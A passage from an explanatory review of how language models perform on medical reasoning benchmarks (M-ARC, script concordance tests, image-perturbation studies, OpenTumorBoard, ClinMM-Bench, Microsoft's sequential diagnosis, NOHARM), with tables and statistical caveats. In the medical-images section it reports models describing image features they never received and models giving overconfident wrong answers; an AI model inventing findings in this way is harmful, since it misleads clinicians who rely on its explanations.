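DeepSeek-R1 outscores V3, which had much less reasoning training, by only two points here, compared with 12 to 14 on MedXpertQA. Reasoning training may therefore help models less with breaking a habit than with answering hard but conventional questions. However, a test with 100 questions could easily miss a real difference of several points.

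Kim and colleagues also asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by no more than ten days, and measured confidence by how well the answers agreed. The models were overconfident and often repeated the same wrong answer, so asking a model twice is a poor way to check it.

The obvious objection to M-ARC is that its questions are strange. Three physicians had voted on whether each question was reasonable for a new medical graduate, yet qualified doctors missed a third of them. If some questions are ambiguous or have the wrong official answer, a low score may reflect flaws in the questions rather than in the model.

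To check this, Kim and colleagues examined the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. DeepSeek-R1 answered nine consistently right, eight consistently wrong and three inconsistently. They argue that faulty questions would have produced inconsistent answers. That may hold for ambiguous questions, but a wrong official answer would make a good model look consistently wrong, so those eight questions are the most suspect. The team inspected them and found no systematic flaw.

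Their data provide a better reply to the objection that the questions were ambiguous. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on the 20 questions that most physicians got wrong, about the same as on the whole test, while the physicians scored 36% on those and 73% on the rest. Ambiguity should have lowered both scores on the same questions, so the model's difficulties seem to have been mostly different from the physicians'.

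*MedEinst* (2026) applies the same idea to more ordinary medicine, using pairs of cases in which a change to the findings should change the diagnosis. Leading models did well on the original cases but were still highly prone to statistical shortcuts on the altered ones. M-ARC's results are therefore less likely to be due only to its unusual patients.

### How much a new finding should count

In a script concordance test, a tool from medical education, the examinee reads a short case and a hypothesis, receives one new piece of information, and rates how it affects the hypothesis instead of giving a final answer. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, describe the test as a way to assess reasoning in ambiguous situations, where experts may disagree.

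In an invented example, a 68-year-old woman suddenly becomes breathless three days after a hip replacement, and her doctor suspects a blood clot in the lungs. The examinee then learns that her temperature is 37.7°C and must choose a number from −2 (the clot is now much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A slightly raised temperature is common after surgery and can accompany either a clot or a chest infection, so it should change the likelihood of a clot little.

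The score depends on a panel of experienced doctors who have answered the same question. In the usual method:

credit for an answer = panel members who chose it / panel members who chose the most popular answer

Suppose that 15 doctors answered as follows:

| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who chose it | 0 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Credit | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

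A model that treats the temperature as strong evidence of pneumonia and answers −2 gets no points. It might still identify the clot correctly on an ordinary exam, where the other findings would outweigh its mistake.

Scores on script concordance tests rise with experience. Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009), in *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, gave one to 155 people. After the team cut the test from 90 questions to 70, medical students averaged 52, trainee specialists 71 and specialists 77.

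McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 such questions for language models in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, later published in *NEJM AI*. The questions came from ten sets covering several specialties and countries. Nine of the sets were newly released, according to PCMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training.

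AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that the models often did worse than senior trainees. In ICT&Health's *Study*, McCoy explains that the models misjudge uncertainty, give too much weight to trivial details and fail to revise their conclusions when the information changes. McCoy added that some training intended to make models more helpful has made them more overconfident.

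This result matters for the comparison between knowledge and reasoning because a question like the one about the temperature requires little rare knowledge, but the model must judge how strongly a common fact bears on a particular case. General reasoning training rewards a model for reaching a definite answer, and may give it little practice in deciding that a clinical finding hardly matters.

But a model with sound judgement can still score low. The points on the scale have no fixed meaning, so when two doctors both raise the probability of a clot from 30% to 60%, one may call this +1 and the other +2. A model that uses the ends of the scale more freely than the panel will lose marks even when its underlying estimate is sound. The panel can also be wrong, and a small one gives unstable scores. *ER-Reason* (2025), which uses the same format for emergency medicine, relies on three physicians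 because of the work involved, though it notes that the traditional method needs a large panel.

### Medical images

The broadest set of alterations concerns questions that combine text with an image. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on cases from the journals NEJM and JAMA. A version of the work appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. The preprint gives these results for two of the strongest models:

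| Alteration | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Image removed, JAMA questions | 86.6% → 82.9% | 84.8% → 74.9% |
| Image removed, NEJM questions | 80.9% → 67.6% | 80.0% → 65.0% |
| Image removed, 175 NEJM questions that need it | 66.3% → 37.7% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| Options also reordered, same 175 questions without images | 37.7% → 32.0% | 37.1% → 33.1% |
| Image swapped, 40 NEJM questions | 83.3% → 51.7% | 80.8% → 47.5% |

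The small loss of accuracy on JAMA questions when the images are removed reflects the test more than the models. If the written history is enough to reach the diagnosis, a good doctor would not need the image either.

The 175 NEJM questions are more revealing because clinicians had agreed that nobody could answer them without the image. Many ask only for the diagnosis. Random guessing would score 20%, but GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the images. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, which is arguably the best response. The other models' guessing is partly excusable because the prompt told them to reply only with an option.

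Gu and colleagues also replaced the wrong options one at a time with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's score fell to 20%, the level of chance, once all four had been replaced. The original options must have helped it guess, either because they made the right answer easier to identify or because the model had memorized the set from its training data. With the image, the same replacement raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9%, as expected when the wrong options are obviously irrelevant.

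The evidence about the order of options is much weaker. Without the image, GPT-5 answered ten fewer of 175 questions correctly after the options were reordered, which Gu and colleagues treat as a sign of shortcuts. With the image, it answered eight more correctly after reordering, which they attribute largely to random variation. Random variation could also explain much of the drop without the image, although several models did worse.

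In the last test, Gu and colleagues replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. Scores fell by more than 30 points, which they interpret as a reliance on learned links between pictures and answers. But a model that ignored the new image and kept its old answer would have scored close to zero. GPT-5 scored 51.7%, so it changed its answer to fit the image about half the time. They acknowledge that some of the new images may also have been harder to read, and no doctors attempted the altered questions for comparison.

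The team also read the models' explanations and found that some described features of an image the model had never received. The chosen answer could still be correct in those cases. A doctor who used the explanation to check the answer would be reassured by an invented finding.

### Whether newer models recover

Gu and colleagues found that successive generations of models improved modestly on their stress tests. The newest model in the preprint was GPT-5, so the results may not hold for the models available in December 2026.

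Later reasoning models also did better on text questions, at least for some alterations. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini lost far less accuracy than the ordinary models when the correct option was removed, and DeepSeek-R1 largely withstood the misleading prefix.

Progress is less clear on M-ARC. The models that Warner and colleagues tested in *Medmarks* averaged 36.8% on it, less than half the average on MedQA. Many of those models are small, so the figure does not show how close the best ones now come to the physicians' 66%. *Medmarks* also found that small models were usually the most sensitive to the order of the answer options. The exception was Grok 4 (July 2025), which was among the most sensitive even though it ranked third of all the models on the tests with checkable answers.

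## Cases that unfold over several steps

An examination question supplies every relevant finding at once, including those that somebody had to think to look for. A doctor with a new patient has to choose what to ask and which tests to order, revise the diagnosis if a result contradicts it, and then plan treatment. Script concordance questions cover only a small part of this, a single revision after one new finding.

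### One examination question in stages

Here is an invented question in the usual style. A 62-year-old man has sudden, tearing chest pain that spreads to his back. His blood pressure is 168/94 in the right arm and 126/80 in the left. An ECG, which records the heart's electrical activity, suggests a heart attack. He takes apixaban, a drug that slows clotting. What is the best next test?

The answer is a CT scan of the aorta. The unequal pressures suggest aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. The tear can also block an artery that feeds the heart, which would explain the ECG.

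In an emergency department, the same man might say only that his chest hurts.

| What the doctor knows | What the doctor has to do |
|---|---|
| The man has chest pain. | Order an ECG and ask how the pain began. |
| The ECG suggests a heart attack. | Treat a heart attack at once, or look for another cause. |
| The pain was sudden and tearing, and spread to his back. | Think of dissection and measure the pressure in both arms. |
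| The pressures differ by 42 points. | Hold back drugs that prevent clotting and order the scan. |
| The scan shows a tear close to the heart. | Lower his heart rate and blood pressure, call a surgeon and ask what medicines he takes. |
| He took apixaban this morning. | Weigh the risk of bleeding in surgery against the risk of waiting. |

The most dangerous mistake is accepting the ECG at face value early in the case. A doctor who does this may give anti-clotting drugs, which can kill a patient with a torn aorta, and may never order the scan. The examination question cannot test for this mistake because it already gives the second blood pressure.

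Small error rates also compound over several steps. If a model makes each of four decisions correctly 90% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it gets through all four only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Later findings can expose an earlier mistake, though, so a model that revises well could do much better.

### Replies in tumour board meetings

At a tumour board, surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists meet to decide how to treat patients with cancer. *OpenTumorBoard* (Li, Ge and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a test made from 219 recorded meetings on YouTube, which covered 611 patients. In one meeting, the board considered giving a man more radiation where his prostate had been, but dropped the idea when the radiation oncologist pointed out that the man had already received 71.8 gray there. After 32 turns of discussion, the board settled on monitoring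 how quickly his PSA, a blood marker of prostate cancer, doubled.

The team used GPT-5.4 to extract the questions and replies from the transcripts, and used language models to remove details that would reveal the board's decision. Three doctors reviewed 447 question-and-reply pairs and gave 92.6% of the replies the top rating for correctness.

In the main test, a model receives a summary of the case, the slides, a specialist role and one question from the meeting. It must answer in no more than three sentences. The test has 4,844 such specialist turns. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, compares each answer with what the specialist said and scores how clinically equivalent they are:

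- 1: wrong, contradictory, unresponsive or potentially harmful
- 2: a little correct information, with a major error or omission
- 3: the right general direction, but without an important condition, reason, doubt or consequence for treatment
- 4: the same core meaning, with minor omissions
- 5: the same recommendation, reasons, conditions and degree of certainty

In one example in the prompt, the board asks whether a 69-year-old man could have focal therapy, which treats only part of the prostate. The surgeon would offer it after warning him that the cancer could return, and explains that all the tests show the tumour in the same spot. An answer that recommended the therapy without the warning would probably score 3.

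Li and colleagues tested nine models with openly available weights.

| Model | Type | Equivalence, out of 5 | Answers with a critical error | Answers with an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | General | 3.43 | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | General | 3.33 | 6.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | General | 3.08 | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | General | 3.02 | 12.1% | 28.7% |
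| Meditron3-70B | Medical | 3.01 | 11.2% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | General | 2.97 | 10.2% | 15.0% |
| MedGemma 27B | Medical | 2.88 | 13.7% | 23.1% |
| HuatuoGPT-3-32B | Medical | 2.67 | 23.1% | 74.5% |
| MedReason-8B | Medical | 2.09 | 43.5% | 51.9% |

The medical specialist models did no better than the general ones. Three of the four came last, and Meditron3 only matched a general model a fifth of its size. The team did not test the general models that the specialists were built from, so these results do not show that medical training was useless.

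The scores also varied with the type of question.

| Type of turn | Questions | Average of nine models | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Its unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification question | 178 | 3.30 | 3.65 | 8.4% |
| Interpreting findings | 1,284 | 3.17 | 3.65 | 10.3% |
| Agreement or support | 178 | 3.07 | 3.42 | 8.4% |
| Next action | 654 | 2.97 | 3.46 | 5.7% |
| Uncertainty | 339 | 2.95 | 3.38 | 9.7% |
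| Eligibility for a treatment or trial | 322 | 2.95 | 3.48 | 9.9% |
| Treatment recommendation | 1,139 | 2.75 | 3.26 | 10.8% |
| Suggesting a clinical trial | 73 | 2.69 | 3.14 | 31.5% |
| Discussing evidence | 677 | 2.69 | 3.23 | 23.5% |

Missing knowledge is at least as likely to explain the low scores for trials and evidence as poor evidence-based reasoning, which is Li and colleagues' explanation. The models could not search the literature, so they had to recall which trials exist and what their results were. They did better at interpreting findings, which depends more on inference from the slides. The high rates of unsupported claims on the trial and evidence questions may also be partly an artefact of the marking. The marker counts a claim as unsupported if it appears in neither the case material nor the specialist's reply, so a true statement about a trial that the specialist did not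 mention could count against the model.

### Whether general reasoning has been enough

Li and colleagues conclude from these results that advances in general reasoning have not led to clinically meaningful reasoning, and that models need further adaptation for this work. Even the best general reasoning model left out important parts of the specialists' answers and made a critical error in about one reply in 18.

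That error rate is a good reason not to let the model answer in place of a specialist. But the study cannot show how far the model is from a competent human, because no second specialist answered the same questions. Two good oncologists may recommend different treatments, or give different reasons for the same one, and a second oncologist who differed from the first in either way would lose marks here. The team also acknowledges that nobody has yet checked the automatic marker against clinicians.

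The three highest-scoring models all reasoned before answering, so the results do not show that reasoning training failed to help. However, the two lowest-scoring models, both medical, also reasoned before answering.

A harder version of the test included commercial models. Each of 14 models received only the summary and slides, wrote out an entire meeting and stated the board's conclusion. On another five-point scale, a 2 means the plan differs materially from the board's, and a 3 means the overall plan is right but one substantial part is wrong or missing. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.6 shared the top score of 2.78, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 2.53.

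The task is unusual because one model has to fill every specialist's role. If a radiation oncologist at the meeting mentioned an earlier dose that was not in the summary or slides, no model could consider it. Models also lose marks for sensible recommendations that the board did not make. The low scores are therefore stronger evidence that models fail to reproduce a board's decision than that their own plans are bad.

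The team also tested its recommended adaptation on a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Fine-tuning on 366 recorded cases raised the model's score from 1.58 to 1.67, and reinforcement learning raised it to 1.86. The gain from fine-tuning came mostly from better formatting. Before training, the model failed to write a usable conclusion in 22 of 184 cases, each of which scored 1, and afterwards it failed in only three. Without these failures, the average is about 1.66 before training, 1.68 after fine-tuning and 1.88 after reinforcement learning. The gain from reinforcement learning therefore remains, but the reward relied partly on the same marking scheme as the test.

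### Following a case as images arrive

ClinMM-Bench tests whether a model can revise its diagnosis over several rounds. Yang, Xuan and colleagues built it in July 2026 from 1,089 published case reports with 3,760 images, and describe it in *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases*. The model receives the history, test results and images over an average of 5.45 rounds. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each score its diagnosis as 0 (wrong), 1 (partly correct) or 2 (completely correct), and the team averages the two scores.

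| Model | Average score, out of 2 | Completely correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort (August 2025) | 1.140 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 1.031 | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (2025) | 0.718 | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking version | 0.657 | 9.3% |
| MedGemma 27B (2025) | 0.606 | 6.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 0.591 | 5.8% |
| MedGemma 4B (2025) | 0.485 | 2.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B (2025) | 0.435 | 2.5% |

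Medical training helped the smaller Gemma model. MedGemma 4B beat Gemma 3 4B in six of the eight specialties, and its overall lead of 0.050 is probably not due to chance. The largest gain was 0.241 in kidney medicine, but that specialty had only 29 cases. Radiology, with 679 cases and a gain of 0.051, accounts for most of the overall lead. The two models got the same share of cases completely right, so the gain came from answers that were partly right.

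At 27 billion parameters, MedGemma did better than Gemma in five specialties but had no advantage in kidney medicine, neurology or radiology, and its overall lead of 0.015 could easily be due to chance. On the examination-style tests in *Medmarks*, by contrast, MedGemma beat Gemma at both sizes.

Medical training had a more consistent effect on unsupported statements. Yang and colleagues split each model's explanation into individual statements and compared them with the reasoning in the original report. The share of unsupported statements was lower for MedGemma than for Gemma, by 6.4 percentage points between the small models and 2.0 points between the large models. MedGemma mentioned about the same share of the important facts as Gemma, so its main improvement was making fewer unsupported statements.

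Yang and colleagues also report that reasoning did not reliably improve diagnosis, but their results differed by model. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL scored lower than the standard version at all three sizes tested, while GPT-5 rose from 27.3% to 33.9% completely correct when it had more room to reason. GPT-5 was one of the markers, which may have inflated its scores, but it marked both of its own versions, so any bias probably affected both. The benefit of reasoning seems to depend on how well a developer has trained the model to use it.

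Some of the errors are failures to revise a diagnosis. In one case, a model initially diagnosed melanoma under a fingernail or toenail and did not change this after a scan and a tissue examination pointed to a benign tumour. In another, a model identified the fever, the abnormal brain scan and the antibodies in the spinal fluid, but attributed them to an autoimmune disease instead of tick-borne encephalitis. The second error looks more like a missing link between the findings and the disease than a failure to detect the findings.

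### Choosing the questions and tests

Unlike ClinMM-Bench, which gives the model each new finding automatically, Microsoft's test requires the model to ask. To build it, Nori, Daswani and colleagues turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into staged encounters, described in the June 2025 preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. Each starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The model or doctor then asks questions, orders tests and eventually commits to one diagnosis.

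A second language model, the "gatekeeper", holds the full case and releases a finding only in response to a specific request. If someone orders a test that the original article does not mention, the gatekeeper generates a result that fits the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its responses flagged eight as potentially problematic and found none that gave away the diagnosis. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale, and a score of 4 or more counts as correct.

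Microsoft also built MAI-DxO, an orchestrator program that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, another picks tests that would distinguish between them, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 (April 2025), working alone, fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. With the orchestrator, o3 considered poisons available in a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

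| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the orchestrator, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with the orchestrator and a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the accuracy came from the general model. Without a budget limit, the orchestrator improved o3's accuracy by only 3.3 points, a gain that was not statistically significant, though it cut costs by 40%. It helped weaker models more, and the average gain across models was 11 points.

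The comparison with doctors was much less even. The 21 physicians had a median of 12 years' experience, but 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. They could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, because the original articles are online. They tried only the 56 most recent cases and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. The choice of cases does not explain their low score, since the models tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set.

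Results published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 partly address the objection about resources. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online references, while the orchestrated system scored 83%. Microsoft also added more typical emergency department cases, on which the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The system's lead is therefore not confined to rare cases, although it fell from 47 percentage points to 33.

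The new study again left out specialist teams. The orchestrator itself also seems to matter less on ordinary cases, since Begeek's *DxO* (2026) describes its gains in emergencies as limited. Much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*).

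The simulation is still easier than a clinic in some ways. The gatekeeper answers in clear clinical language, while a real patient may forget or misunderstand. It also has access to the diagnosis when it invents a test result, so its results may mislead less often than real ones. None of the 304 journal cases involves a healthy person, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms. A system that suspected serious disease in everyone would be penalized only for the cost of its tests.

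### A reasoning model and emergency patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, published in *Science* in April 2026, describes six experiments with more than 100 physicians and OpenAI's o1 (2024), a general reasoning model. Peter Brodeur and colleagues at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center used real patients' records for part of their comparison.

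According to Nori and colleagues, an earlier version of the study included *New England Journal of Medicine* puzzles and easier cases from the journal's training platform. The model received the journal cases as complete summaries, so it did not have to decide what to ask. o1 scored 97% and physicians 74% in one experiment on diagnosis, while o1 scored 89% and physicians 34% in one on management, meaning decisions about further care. The lead on management is important because examination questions test management least. It also contrasts with the low scores for treatment recommendations in OpenTumorBoard.

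The most realistic experiment used the records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel. The team graded diagnoses at three points between triage and admission to hospital (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). At triage, when the least information was available, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it for 67.1% of patients, compared with 55.3% for physicians.

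That difference amounts to nine patients. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a 95% interval from about −4 to 27 points, so chance could explain it. The physicians were also giving a second opinion from the written record, without examining the patient, and examination is a large part of what an emergency doctor contributes. The model was given no scans or other images, and it was tested alone, so the experiment does not show how a doctor would perform with its help.

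### Why the results differ

The two *Science* studies are more favourable even though they used older models. Brodeur and colleagues tested o1, and the Microsoft preprint relied mainly on o3. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which did poorly at reproducing tumour board decisions, are much newer.

The kind of decision is a better explanation. A published puzzle has a confirmed diagnosis and usually includes the clues that lead to it. In most tumour board discussions, the specialists know the patient has cancer and have to choose a treatment, sometimes after the standard ones have failed. Several plans may be reasonable, and the choice can depend on a trial the model does not recall.

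ClinMM-Bench also uses published puzzles, so something else must explain its low scores. Part of the explanation is its stricter scoring. GPT-5 was completely correct in 34% of cases but at least partly correct in 79%. Microsoft counts a diagnosis as correct even if it lacks a secondary detail, so some answers that ClinMM-Bench treats as partly correct would probably pass. Images are also a likely cause, because about 62% of the ClinMM-Bench cases are in radiology and the model has to read the scans itself, whereas Microsoft's gatekeeper describes the findings in words.

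Scoring only the final diagnosis can also hide weakness at earlier steps. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which models were accurate on final diagnoses but worse at listing the possible ones. A model with this weakness could do well on a case summary that includes the decisive test result, yet fail to order that test for a real patient. In the chest pain case, it would recognise the torn aorta on the scan but might not list it as a possibility from the ECG.

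Performance also depends on the support around the model. Microsoft's orchestrator makes the model consider alternatives before each test, while the models in OpenTumorBoard had three sentences and no access to the literature. A search tool might raise their scores most on the questions about trials and evidence.

The studies may differ most in whom they compared the models with. Microsoft and Brodeur and colleagues used individual physicians, many of them generalists working outside their usual conditions. OpenTumorBoard uses the recorded answers of specialists, which count as correct by definition. A model could beat most generalists and still fall short of a specialist team, so both sets of results can be right. Researchers could measure any shortfall by putting the same tumour board questions to specialists who had not attended the meetings, and having other doctors mark their answers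 and the models' without knowing which was which.

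## Whether test scores predict harm or benefit in care

A low score on reasoning-heavy questions harms nobody by itself. For a patient to come to harm, the weakness has to make the model give wrong advice, the advice has to be wrong about something serious, and the doctor or patient has to follow it without noticing. The risk is therefore a product of three rates:

harmful decisions per 100 consultations = 100 × P(wrong advice) × P(serious, if wrong) × P(nobody catches it, if serious)

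Suppose a model gives wrong advice in 20% of consultations, a quarter of those errors are serious, and doctors miss half of the serious ones. With these invented figures, 100 consultations would lead to 2.5 harmful decisions (100 × 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.5). If weak reasoning causes a fifth of the wrong advice, fixing the reasoning would prevent 0.5 harmful decisions. Without a doctor to check the advice, there would be five harmful decisions, and better reasoning would prevent one.

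Nobody has measured all three rates for the same model. There is some evidence about each, though little of it separates reasoning from knowledge.

### Whether scores track clinical work

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, compared models' scores on nine medical tests and six general ones with their results in published clinical evaluations. They collected 702 results for 85 models from 168 studies. MedQA scores predicted the clinical results best, with a rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean that the two always ranked the models in the same order.

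The paper also reports Kendall's tau, which was 0.52 for MedQA. Ignoring ties, this means that in about 76% of pairs of models, the one with the higher MedQA score also did better in the clinical evaluation, compared with 50% expected by chance. MedQA scores predicted performance fairly well on diagnosis, treatment and clinical knowledge, but much less well on communication with patients, overall management and extracting information from records.

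The 0.59 figure may be too high, because many of the "clinical" evaluations were themselves tests. Two-thirds of the results came from multiple-choice questions, and 39% came from quizzes or board examinations. On the other hand, the average clinical task compared only 3.6 models. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1, so even a good predictor will often seem to fail. Kim and Yoon also had to estimate 42% of the medical test scores because nobody had published them.

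The results for non-medical tests are more surprising. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, correlated with clinical performance as strongly as MedMCQA scores did (0.540 against 0.539), and HumanEval, a programming test, was close behind at 0.524. Reasoning that transfers from mathematics to medicine could explain this, but so could the tendency of larger and newer models to be better at everything.

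*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) covers a wider range of work, including writing notes, answering patients' messages and assigning billing codes. It tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 on 37 benchmarks. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, ranked highest, each winning 66% of its comparisons with other models.

MedHELM concludes that general benchmarks cannot reliably predict performance on medical tasks. GPT-4o fell from the 80th percentile on general rankings to the 56th on the medical one, and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from the 86th to the 44th. With nine models, one place equals about 11 percentile points, so GPT-4o's fall of 24 points is only about two places.

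One reason for the weak link between scores and care may be the way researchers build the tests. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, audited 56 medical benchmarks against a checklist of 46 criteria called MedCheck, and published the final version at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026. A language model gave each benchmark a first set of scores, which three researchers then corrected. The preprint reports these failings:

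| Failing | Share of the 56 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Does not deal with contamination | 88% |
| Data not diverse or representative enough | 66% |
| No clear audit or expert review of the data | 55% |
| Does not follow a formal medical standard, such as the ICD list of diseases | 50% |
| Leaves safety and fairness out of the design | 45% |
| Measures only one thing, such as accuracy | 34% |

Some of these failings matter more than others. A benchmark can predict good care without using ICD codes, but one that measures only accuracy does not distinguish harmless errors from fatal ones. The audit relied on public documents, so a team that checked its data without saying so would score lower. Chen and colleagues did not test whether benchmarks that meet more of the criteria predict clinical performance better. Evidence that they do would be the best argument for using the checklist.

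None of this work tests whether a model that does badly on reasoning-heavy questions gives worse advice. The closest evidence comes from *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), by Yubin Kim and colleagues at MIT. They studied hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. Of the hallucinations that remained after chain-of-thought prompting, physicians attributed 64–72% to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events rather than to missing knowledge.

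That supports the view that weak reasoning produces wrong advice. However, the physicians had to infer the cause of each error from the text, and experts often disagree even about whether an examination question requires reasoning. For example, a model's factual error about how fast a drug acts may look like an error in reasoning about timing.

The same study compared seven general models with four medical specialist models. The median share of answers without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the specialists. This suggests that a hospital should not assume a medical model is more truthful. It does not show that medical training causes hallucinations, because the general group included much stronger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

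### How serious the errors are

An examination score counts every wrong answer equally. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduces a benchmark, NOHARM, that instead grades answers by how much they could harm the patient. Its cases come from written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford Health Care sent to specialists about their patients. The team chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details to protect the patients' identities. Specialists approved ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

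The team asked eight language models for good and bad suggestions in each case and condensed these into 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular blood test. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9:

- An action rated 7 to 9 should be in the advice, and leaving it out is an error of omission.
- An action rated 1 to 3 should not be in the advice, and recommending it is an error of commission.
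- An action rated 4 to 6 is uncertain and counts as neither kind of error.

Ratings of 1 and 9 mark the most serious errors. Omitting an action rated 9 is a severe error, omitting one rated 8 is moderate, and omitting one rated 7 is mild. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors agreed, so the published rates are probably underestimates.

The main score gives a mild error a weight of 1, a moderate one 8 and a severe one 24. Take a woman with a simple bladder infection, and suppose, with invented ratings, that the right advice includes an antibiotic (weight 24), a urine test (8) and a warning about when to come back (8). A model recommends the antibiotic, the urine test and an unnecessary scan (8), but forgets the warning. Then:

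precision = (24 + 8) / (24 + 8 + 8) = 0.80

recall = (24 + 8) / (24 + 8 + 8) = 0.80

The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is also 0.80. If the model had forgotten the antibiotic instead, it would have made a severe error and scored zero for the whole case. (The full method also deducts points for very long answers.)

The team tested 20 language models and four clinical AI assistants. Following the systems' advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the system left out an important test, treatment or referral.

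Part of this pattern may come from the scoring. A model that implies an action without stating it can lose marks for an omission, and the automatic marker has to classify each item on a long list as covered or not. However, the marker agreed with physicians (kappa 0.80) about as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.78).

*IatroBench* (2026) found the same pattern with a different method. All six models it tested averaged higher scores for harm from omissions than for harm from wrong recommendations. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for wrong recommendations. Claude Opus had the lowest average for omissions, at 0.79, but it also did the marking.

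Models also make serious errors when answering patients' own questions. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports that Draelos and colleagues put 222 such questions to versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3, and found 5–13% of the answers unsafe.

It is hard to tell whether an omission comes from a gap in knowledge or in reasoning. A model that doesn't suggest scanning the aorta of the man with tearing chest pain and unequal blood pressures makes a severe error of omission. NOHARM records the same error whether the model failed to connect the findings, lacked the knowledge that a torn aorta can mimic a heart attack, or identified the need for a scan but left it out to keep the answer short.

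The clinical AI assistants did better than the general models on NOHARM. This result agrees with the study that OpenEvidence supported and conflicts with the one by Vishwanath and colleagues. The assistants may have done better because they retrieve guidelines, which often list everything a doctor should do. The team had to ask the companies for access, so the four products may not represent the whole market.

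General models improved when a second model reviewed the first one's advice. But the choice and order of the models mattered, and some combinations did worse than a single model. All of the best combinations had GPT-5.5 write the final answer.

#### What ordinary scores leave out

The first version of the NOHARM preprint, from December 2025, reported correlations of 0.61 to 0.64 between safety and scores on existing benchmarks. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that a straight line through the data accounts for:

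0.61² = 0.37 and 0.64² = 0.41

Ordinary scores accounted for about 40% of the differences in safety. Some of the remaining roughly 60% is measurement error, so not all of it reflects a separate ability called safety.

In the current version, from 2026, stronger models cause severe harm less often when all the models are compared. Among the better half of the models on each benchmark, however, general ability barely predicts the rate of severe harm. A hospital could reasonably use MedQA to reject a very weak model, but not to choose between two of the best.

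Some weakening is inevitable in any such comparison. Models in the top half have similar scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation even if the underlying relationship is unchanged. NOHARM also has less data than its 1,100 tasks suggest, because the 11 versions of a case tend to produce the same errors. The team puts the correlation between results within a case at roughly 0.5 to 0.85. By the standard formula, this makes the whole set worth between 116 and 183 independent cases:

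1,100 / (1 + 10 × 0.85) = 116 and 1,100 / (1 + 10 × 0.5) = 183

NOHARM has so few cases that a severe error rate of 3% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. It can distinguish a model with a 3% rate from one with a 20% rate, but not from one with a 5% rate.

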